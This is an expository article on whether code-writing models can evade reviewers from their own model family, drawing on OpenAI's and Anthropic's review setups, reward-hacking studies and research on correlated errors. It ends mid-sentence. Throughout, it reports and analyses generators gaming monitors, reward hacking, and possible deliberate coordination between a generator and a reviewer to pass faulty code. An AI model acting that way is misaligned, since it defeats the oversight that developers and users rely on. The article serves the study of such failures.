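# Reward hacking against code reviewers from the same model family

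## How one model family came to write code and review it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, the author submits the change as a *pull request*, which shows the lines to be added and removed and lets others comment on them. A colleague reads it and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once it's approved, someone merges it into the shared code.

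Large language models now both write code and review it. The *code generator* writes a change, and the *reviewer* reads it and either passes it or reports faults. The two often come from the same *model family*, meaning that they share weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour), that they were trained from a common base model, or that one developer made both with similar data and methods. The worry is that training, selection or repeated review might lead a generator to produce faulty code that its reviewer passes, and that this might be more likely when both come from the same family.

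### How the reviewer became a model

AI models wrote code before they reviewed it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that this code was subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* notes that no comparable figure exists for the whole industry.

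Human review did not speed up to match the writing of code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools to isolate the tools' effect. Coding agents made writing code more productive, but reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The problem was extreme at Anthropic, where the number of changes landing each day in the main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, as Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the Claude Code team has also automated most of the reading. The automated reviewer is Claude too, as the practitioner's blog paddo (2026)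 notes in *Claude Reviewing Claude*.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by LeadDev, a media company for engineers and engineering leaders, of 377 people in those roles in the United States and Europe. About 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer and so has an interest in the results, sponsored the survey, and only 325 people finished the questionnaire.

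The figure from GitHub's public record is lower, though it counts individual pull requests instead of organisations and leaves out private code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests that coding agents opened between January 2024 and April 2026. An identifiable AI reviewer commented on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, and for 208,145 of those the reviewer was the same product as the author. GitHub's Copilot accounts for four fifths of the same-product cases. The practice is very new, and the quarterly count rose from 40 at the start of 2025 to 57,080 two quarters later. Reviews of agents' work often involve no humans. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the rest,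 agents alone reviewed 59% and humans alone 10%.

### Three places where a verdict can act

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent for a button that lets customers download their invoices. The agent's code checks that the customer is logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that customer, so any customer could download anyone's invoices. All the tests pass because none of them covers that case.

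According to Wang's account of the Claude Code team, review of such a change starts before the pull request is opened. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the changed lines in a fresh context, without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote them. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate security review follows, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change (none, one or two) based on its risk, though some parts of the code always need a person. After the checks run one last time, Anthropic's own staff use the new version first, the public gets it in stages, and the team can roll it back. If the classifier rates the change to the invoice code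 as low-risk, Claude therefore reviews the code with the missing ownership check several times, but no person has to review it.

In all of these uses, the reviewer's verdict acts as a *check before release*, but it can also act as a *filter among candidates*. The simplest form is best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N versions and the system keeps the one the reviewer rates highest. A revision loop can work in a similar way. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly picks up an issue that a reviewer found and updates the pull request before the author returns. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request there went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

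Most such rounds presumably repair real faults, but each round also gives the reviewer another chance to miss any fault that remains. If a reviewer independently misses a fault one time in five, and the revisions never fix it, the probability that at least one of five rounds passes the change is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A model's misses are surely not independent from one round to the next, which would lower the number. Still, revising until the reviewer approves is a search for approval, and it can end with a repaired program or with a fault the reviewer does not see, even if neither model's weights change.

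The remaining place is training, which happens long before the engineer asks for anything. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes coding tasks that consist of a snapshot of a repository, a description of an issue and a hidden suite of tests, with the model rewarded for passing the tests. The method scales because it needs no human judgment.

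It also invites *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. The same thing happens when an agent only rewrites its code repeatedly to raise a visible score. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues let agents optimise programs against visible evaluations and held other evaluations back. The visible score rose and the held-back score did not in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, a set of tasks in programming graphics chips, and in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), by contrast, selected agents by a numeric grade over successive versions, and the later versions hacked less on a separate family of tasks.

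Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so developers also use a model's judgment as a reward. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's models, studied an automated agent as the verifier for long tasks. The team found that careful verifier design can suppress reward hacking, but that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator grows more capable. The model that provides rewards need not be the reviewer that customers use. OpenAI keeps the two separate, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Its training-time checks may raise many false alarms and use extra information about the task, while the shipped reviewer must work without that information and avoid wasting developers' time. A generator can therefore come from the same model family as its reviewer without having trained against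 that reviewer's verdicts.

### Counting what a reviewer misses

Take 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and a reviewer that performs as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer passes the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false-accept rate* is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer passes, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Some papers call this the false-positive rate because they count a pass as the positive result. *Precision* is the share of reports that are right, here 16 out of 24, or two thirds. Of the 76 changes that are released, one in 19 is faulty.

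A real measurement falls near these numbers. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models identified 70 of the 89, a recall of 78.7%. This probably overstates their ability, because the request told them to look for security problems and every sample had one, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

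A reviewer told to report every suspicion will catch more faults (higher recall) but raise many more false alarms (lower precision). Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall so that developers would trust what its reviewer does report. Reviewers also reject correct code, commonly enough that *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines whether changing the prompt merely replaces false rejections with false acceptances.

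A company sees every day what share of changes its reviewer flags, but that share alone reveals very little about how many faults get through. In the table, the reviewer flags 24 of 100 changes. Suppose the generator improves and writes only 10 faulty changes in 100. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the reviewer now flags 17 changes and misses 2 faults. Suppose instead that the generator still writes 20 faulty changes, but of kinds the reviewer is worse at detecting, and it catches only 9. It again flags 17 changes, but misses 11 faults. The company can't tell these two cases apart without some independent way of knowing which changes are faulty.

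### Degrees of kinship

"The same model family" covers several relations, which may not all carry the same risk. In the closest, a single model with the same weights writes code under one set of instructions and reviews it under another. In the next closest, a developer trains one base model further for each role, so the writer and reviewer share most of what they know but were trained with different rewards. A developer's successive models may also review each other's code. These models usually have overlapping training data and similar training methods, but their weights may have little in common. Models from different companies can also be related if one was trained on the other's outputs, a practice called distillation.

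In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions for models that grade other models' answers. The two models can be the same, one can inherit from the other (by further training of the other's weights or by training on its outputs), or both can belong to the same family. They found that the closer the relation, the more the grader favoured the related model. Their graders compared answers to general questions, so the result is a reason to consider these relations separately when reading the evidence on code, but it doesn't measure how many bugs a related reviewer misses.

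The distinction between sharing a base model and learning from another model's outputs is also less clear than it once seemed. Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait, such as a fondness for owls, from unrelated data like lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes this result as holding when the two models share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) then varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and found that the transfer requires none of them to match. Experiments on animal preferences cannot show whether tendencies to write or overlook particular bugs transfer the same way.

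In deployed systems, it is usually unknown how closely the model that writes the code is related to the model that reviews it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could identify the product that wrote or reviewed each change but not the model, since one product may run several models and two products may run the same one. Their 208,145 same-product cases therefore can't be treated as a count of models reviewing their own code.

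### Three causes of a missed fault

If the reviewer had approved the invoice code, an outside observer would see only the fault and the approval. At least three different histories could have produced them.

One is a *shared blind spot*, a kind of fault that the generator tends to make and the reviewer tends to miss. If both models learned from code that often lacked the ownership check, the generator leaves it out and the reviewer doesn't flag the omission. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, but concedes that an agent may fail to flag a pattern it tends to write. This blind spot exists before anyone has trained or selected the generator on the reviewer's verdicts.

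Pressure from training or selection works differently. A generator might leave out the ownership check in many different ways, and the reviewer might at first catch most of them. If approval earns reward, training strengthens whatever the approved attempts had in common. Much of that will be good code, but some of it may be whatever made the reviewer overlook the omission. The result is *evasion*, a change in the generator's output that makes a reviewer miss faults it would otherwise catch. The generator doesn't have to plan this, just as bacteria don't plan to become resistant to an antibiotic. Best-of-N selection can have the same effect, but only while it is in use. Evasion should grow with the amount of training or the number of candidates, whereas there is no reason to expect a blind spot left over from earlier training to do so.

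Deliberate coordination is the explanation that requires the most assumptions. The generator would have to write the fault on purpose, expecting a related model to review it, and the reviewer would have to notice the fault and pass it anyway. A generator could also try to deceive an honest reviewer, which requires intent only in the generator. The blind spot and the pressure require no intent in either model, so a high false-accept rate between related models is poor evidence that they are coordinating. Because either could still lead the reviewer to pass faulty code, a lack of coordination is also poor evidence that the reviewer works.

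OpenAI has publicly raised this concern about its own product. In a November 2025 talk, Maja Trębacz, who presented *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), said that OpenAI's reviewer reads every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and that the reviewer and generator are both part of Codex, its coding model. She warned that models could game their monitors (automated checks on a model's behaviour, such as a code reviewer) by writing code in a way that avoids being caught. Because the two are parts of one model, she said, there is a risk of "models avoiding the code reviewer by default". She did not say which of the three histories she had in mind, and "by default" fits the two without intent at least as well as the third. In its written account, OpenAI acknowledges that it has no clean direct measurement of whether this is happening. Instead, it tracks how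 often the reviewer raises useful issues on Codex's code and on people's code. This comparison alone cannot distinguish a generator that makes fewer mistakes from one whose mistakes are harder to see.

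## The case for letting one model family do both jobs

OpenAI has warned that its models might learn to get past their reviewer, but it still uses one model to write and review code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any of it by hand. Codex wrote the code, the tests and the review comments. People could review the roughly 1,500 pull requests but didn't have to, and the team gradually handed almost all of the reviewing to agents. The previous September, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) had recommended Codex as an additional reviewer, not as a replacement for people.

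Lopopolo reports that this has worked well so far, with one exception. Codex copied whatever patterns the repository already contained, including poor ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Agent review evidently did not stop the poor patterns from accumulating. To fix this, the team wrote mechanical rules and had Codex scan for violations in the background.

### Why checking might cost less than writing

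A reviewer can show that a change is wrong by finding one case in which it fails, whereas the generator has to get every part of it right. To write the invoice download, the generator must work out how the application stores invoices and identifies customers. To expose the missing ownership check, the reviewer can log in as one customer and ask for another's invoice. Trębacz and colleagues make this argument for Codex. They write that a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes, a rough measure of computation), while "falsifying a proposed change usually needs only targeted hypothesis generation and checks".

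The idea that checking is easier than writing is much older than language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates it to the difference between recalling something and recognising it, and to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The idea seems to fit code especially well. According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), models can write code well because compilers, type checkers and test suites can confirm that a program is right without having to produce it. If checking is easier, the checker may not have to be the strongest model available, a possibility *Variation in Verification* (2025) raises about the habit of using frontier models as verifiers. By that reasoning, a model as capable as the generator should be more than good enough to review its code.

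But this is an argument about finding faults, and a reviewer also has to pass code. One failing input proves that a change is faulty, but there is no comparably short proof that a change is sound unless someone has written a formal one. When a reviewer passes the invoice code, it has established only that the failures it checked for did not occur. A reviewer that never considers the second customer can finish its check with very little work and miss the fault.

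The gap between checking and writing may also change over time. *The Future of Facts* mentions cases in which models were better at generating than at verifying, and a hypothesis that the two abilities converge when a model repeatedly improves itself. Trębacz and colleagues expect the generator and reviewer to improve in parallel, since they are the same underlying model. This is an advantage over a reviewer that nobody updates, which a new generator could easily surpass. The reviewer still might not stay ahead of the generator, a risk OpenAI's team says it is monitoring.

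The team also tested how much computation a reviewer needs. It collected problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with larger and smaller token budgets. With a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, the reviewer still caught a large share of the severe problems, and extra budget mostly reduced false alarms. Checking therefore took less computation than writing. However, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code as the budget shrank, and the reviewer consistently found more of the known problems in the human-written code. The saving in computation is therefore smaller for model-written code, which is the kind at issue here.

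### Training one model for two jobs

Even if two models start with the same weights, further training can make one a much better critic. OpenAI showed this with CriticGPT, a model it trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, or saved copy of a model's weights. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. To keep the bugs fairly hard to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors also ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

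*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. By a naive extrapolation, the paper estimates that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) to do as well without the special training. When people wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help, a second contractor preferred them to unaided critiques more than 60% of the time.

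Those bugs were human mistakes inserted into a model's code, so catching them doesn't show that a critic can catch the mistakes its own family makes. McAleese and colleagues call this mismatch a key limitation. They also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, but only ones a person had already noticed. On these, the critic trained by reinforcement learning alone reported fewer false problems than ordinary ChatGPT but could miss more real ones, until the researchers added a search over many possible critiques.

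Another of their experiments better supports using a related critic. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", and where it reported a problem, they asked people to re-examine the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. A critic from the same checkpoint can therefore find natural errors that people have missed. However, most of these tasks did not involve code, and the comparison does not count the errors that both the critic and the people missed.

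Prompting alone can also separate the roles to some extent. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one Claude agent wrote applications and another tested them by clicking through the running program. The engineer found that agents tended to praise their own work, and that using a second agent as the judge didn't remove the leniency by itself. But the engineer also found that making the second agent sceptical was "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work".

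The evaluator's instructions still needed several rounds of adjustment. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent", the engineer writes. In early runs the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor after all and approved the work. After the adjustments, the system built a game maker whose games could be played, while a single agent given the same request built one in which the controls did nothing. The larger system also had a planning agent and cost over 20 times as much to run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. With a newer Claude model, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that the generator could now do reliably alone, though it still helped on harder ones.

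### How OpenAI built its reviewer

Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how a change interacts with the rest of the program. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further. Experienced engineers judged the comments, which were on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

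Running code supports the case for a single family because the result of a run doesn't depend on either model's judgment. If the reviewer requests another customer's invoice and receives it, the code is clearly at fault, however the generator and reviewer were trained. But the reviewer still has to choose what to run, so a blind spot shared by both models could survive full access to the repository because neither model tests with a second customer.

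OpenAI gave up some recall to keep developers' trust, and Trębacz and colleagues describe the balance as a sum of expected costs and benefits. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is right, *S* the cost that a right comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. A comment is worth making when

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0, or equivalently *p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

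Suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm wastes one more. If a missed fault would take ten hours to deal with later, the reviewer should report it when the estimated chance that it is real is at least 18%. If it would take only two hours, the threshold rises to 67%. This is sensible for the developer who reads the comments, but when the reviewer reports nothing, it may still have detected a possible fault whose estimated probability was too low to report. OpenAI lets developers adjust this balance with their own instructions, from reporting only the most critical faults to reporting as many as possible.

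OpenAI can accept more false alarms from the checks it uses in training than from a reviewer it ships. Trębacz and colleagues give a further reason for not shipping those checks as the reviewer. A generator that over-optimises for its reward may learn habits that make later review worse, such as writing overly cautious or stylised code. OpenAI therefore treats review as a separate task in training Codex.

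Keeping the two apart removes the most obvious route to evasion, but it separates only the rewards, not the weights. Whatever the generator learns for satisfying one checker might also work on another, particularly if both are built from similar models.

### Does the reviewer remain "similarly effective"?

Trębacz and colleagues have no direct measure of whether the model games its own checks, so they compare the reviewer's comments on Codex's code with its comments on people's code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. They conclude that "the reviewer remains similarly effective", and they take this to suggest that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened.

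The conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of changes a reviewer flags is roughly the fault rate times the recall. If 50% of Codex's changes are faulty and the reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones, it flags 35 changes in 100. If 70% are faulty and it catches 50% of those, it also flags 35. Both results are close to OpenAI's 36%, but the reviewer passes 15 faulty changes in the first case and 35 in the second.

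The edit rate helps to remove false alarms, but the reviewer's recall remains unknown. Assume, generously, one comment per flagged change and an edit whenever the comment is right. The reviewer then found a fault in about 17 of every 100 changes (36% flagged, times a 46% edit rate). This result is consistent with 20 faulty changes and a recall of 83%, or with 33 faulty changes and a recall of 50%. Comparing Codex with people doesn't resolve this either, because nobody knows whether the two make faults equally often. Trębacz and colleagues concede this kind of bias in the comparison, and they don't report the share of human-written pull requests that drew comments.

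An edit is also weak evidence that a comment was right. Imbue (2026), a company that builds AI agents, ran a reviewer on 15 coding tasks that an agent had already solved, and the reviewer raised issues on 8 of them. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned real problems or possible edge cases. A second agent then acted on the comments. Most of the solutions stayed correct, but one broke because the agent changed more than the comment asked for. An edit rate would count all of these edits as successes. At OpenAI, Codex often helps authors respond to review comments, so some of the edits may come from one Codex agent accepting another's comments.

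Authors can also dismiss comments that are correct. Trębacz said in her talk that even experienced engineers whom OpenAI had hired to grade comments found it hard to tell which ones were correct. More than once, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour of digging that Codex was right. The lower edit rate on Codex's code could therefore mean that the comments were worse, or that people understood the code less well and dismissed good comments.

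The experiment with smaller budgets is more informative because it started from known faults and so could measure recall. The reviewer found fewer of the known faults in Codex's code than in people's, which is evidence against the claim that it is "similarly effective" on both. Even this result may overstate how well the reviewer does, because an earlier review model had found all of the faults, so the set cannot include any that every generation of the reviewer misses. Faults that researchers plant themselves would not have this problem.

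OpenAI's evidence shows that a model can find many problems in its own family's code that authors consider worth fixing. Outside users seem to agree, since over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. However, users could react only to the comments it made, so this figure doesn't account for problems it missed.

### Counting what goes wrong afterwards

Anthropic's first published figures on its reviewer were of the same kind as OpenAI's. After the company adopted automated review, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. InfoQ (2026) reports that the reviewer found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Its true error rate is probably higher,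 since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it.

By October 2026 the Claude Code team was judging the whole process by its results. Wang explains that the team considers "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and without an increase in incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo). It tracks how many approvals and comments people contribute and how long each pull request waits for someone. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has only moved people's work from reviewing code to repairing it.

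Between June and September, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40%. The revert rate is better evidence than a comment rate, because a fault that breaks something can lead to a revert even if the reviewer approved the code. If Claude's reviewers had been missing a growing number of serious, visible faults, the share of reverts should have risen.

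The reverted share is still only a rough measure of the reviewer. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by a fifth. The team can also respond to a fault by switching a feature off or merging a correction, and neither counts as a revert. A faulty change also won't be reverted until someone notices the problem. The invoice fault could go unnoticed for months, because every customer who downloads their own invoice gets the right one. The reviewer is also one layer among several, so the drop in the share might be due more to better tests or a better generator.

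Some of the team's other practices address these weaknesses. According to paddo's summary, the team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the score. Unlike OpenAI's set of known faults, these faults got past the checks of the time, though they too are only the ones somebody eventually noticed. Some parts of the code, including billing, always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

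Every model in the process is Claude, and few developers elsewhere have another company's model review their code either. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that a different AI product reviewed only about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests they identified on GitHub. One exception is paddo, whose logs for five weeks in September and October contain 51 cases in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change after Claude had. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them.

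He makes clear that this is an anecdote. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort, some code changed between the two reviews, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were real. Most importantly, he did not have Claude review the same changes a second time, so we can't tell from the log how many of those bugs a second Claude review would have found.

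## The case that related models miss the same faults

A second Claude review might have found the bugs in paddo's log just as well as another company's model did. Or Claude may be bad at reviewing the kinds of code it is bad at writing. If so, using a reviewer from the same model family itself weakens the review, because of the shared blind spots described earlier. Such a reviewer could have high recall on faults in general and still do poorly on the faults in the code it actually reviews.

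### How shared weak spots add up

Let *x* be a coding task, *d*(*x*) the chance that the generator makes a fault on it, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses the fault if there is one. A fault then escapes on that task with probability *d*(*x*)*m*(*x*). Averaging over all the tasks the generator receives gives the escape rate, E[*dm*], where E stands for the average. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so Cov(*d*, *m*) = E[*dm*] − E[*d*]E[*m*], and therefore

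escape rate = E[*d*]E[*m*] + Cov(*d*, *m*).

A company that knew only its generator's error rate and its reviewer's miss rate, and assumed the two were independent, would predict the product E[*d*]E[*m*]. The covariance is positive when the reviewer misses faults more often on the tasks where the generator errs more often.

Suppose half of all tasks are routine and half involve permissions. The generator makes a fault on 5% of the routine tasks and 35% of the permission tasks, and the reviewer misses 10% of the routine faults and 50% of the permission faults. The average fault rate *d* is 0.20 and the average miss rate *m* is 0.30, so if the two were independent, 60 faults would escape per 1,000 changes. But the 500 routine changes contain 25 faults, of which 2.5 escape, and the 500 permission changes contain 175 faults, of which 87.5 escape, for a total of 90. The reviewer therefore catches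 only 55% of the generator's faults, although a test set with equal numbers of routine and permission faults would show 70% recall.

The arithmetic would be the same if the two models came from different companies. Permission code may be harder for all writers and reviewers, and that alone would produce a positive covariance. The family effect is only the covariance beyond that. For example, an unrelated reviewer might also miss 30% of faults on average, but 20% of the routine faults and 40% of the permission faults. It would let 75 faults through. Of the related reviewer's 30 escapes beyond the independent prediction, 15 would then be due to difficulty and 15 to the family relationship. Evidence for a family effect therefore has to show that related models fail together more than equally good unrelated models do.

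Some of the family effect could also arise within a single task. One generator might omit the ownership check on invoices, while another includes it but compares the wrong identifiers. A reviewer might notice only one of these faults. Its miss rate would then depend on which generator wrote the code, and an estimate of *m* from another generator's faults could be far off.

### Programs written by strangers

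Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently.

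In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

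The universities are the closest equivalent to model families in this experiment, but they don't explain the overlap. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove the individual mistakes and leave the common ones. If compilers and tests do have that effect, it also applies to code review, because a pull request usually reaches its reviewer after the tests have passed. The remaining faults may then be disproportionately the kind that many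 people, or many models, overlook.

Eckhardt and Lee had already modelled this in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs from teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. In their model, *d* and *m* in the formula above are the same function, so the covariance is a variance, which is never negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and showed that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely. The covariance can even be negative. If the reviewer in the example missed 50% of the routine faults and 10% of the permission faults, only 30 faults per 1,000 changes would escape, half of what independence predicts. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats a negative covariance as unlikely in practice,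 but notes that otherwise the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case.

The argument for using another company's reviewer is essentially Littlewood and Miller's, applied to model families instead of development methods. It has the same weakness as the older research on software diversity. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement about how much.

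In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI models in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, and asked each model for one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. If these 48 had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but the actual number was 429. The failures overlapped across languages and across agent systems. Shape of Code reports nearly the same number of joint failures for each language (426 in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust), although the numbers expected under independence were 6, 57 and 6.

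Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. A reviewer, related or not, usually works from the same task description as the generator, so it can misread the task in the same way. Extra versions still helped despite the overlap. A majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

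These experiments compare models only as writers, so they don't measure how often a related reviewer would miss the same fault. The previous section's argument about checking and writing suggests that a reviewer may still recognise a mistake it would have made itself.

### Models that agree on wrong answers

Much more data exists on language models in general, though most of it comes from exam questions instead of code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

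Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much of this agreement is associated with models being related. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added another 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2. These effects are small compared with the 27 to 30 points by which the average pair's agreement exceeds chance. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others' errors about 5.5 points more often.

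However, whether two models come from the same company is a crude measure of how closely they are related. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to build on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A regression coefficient that averages over all of a company's models will understate the effect for pairs this close, and a generator and its reviewer are often closer still. Company labels also miss some relations. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

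*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that judge others' work favour models similar to themselves. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the paper's similarity measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If *c* is the observed agreement and *c*₀ the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies, their similarity is (*c* − *c*₀)/(1 − *c*₀). Nine judge models marked other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

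In one case, a Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a much larger Llama model as 67% correct, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and higher marks is still only a correlation. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that showing causation would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it worse. A judge might also be lenient toward its own family's output, which is a separate question from whether it can see the error and is covered in a later section.

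Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. If the trend has continued, a reviewer from another company is a less independent check than it used to be, and whether the reviewer comes from the same model family matters less for the best models than for weak ones.

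The estimate that nine leading models carry only about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *k* voters with average correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

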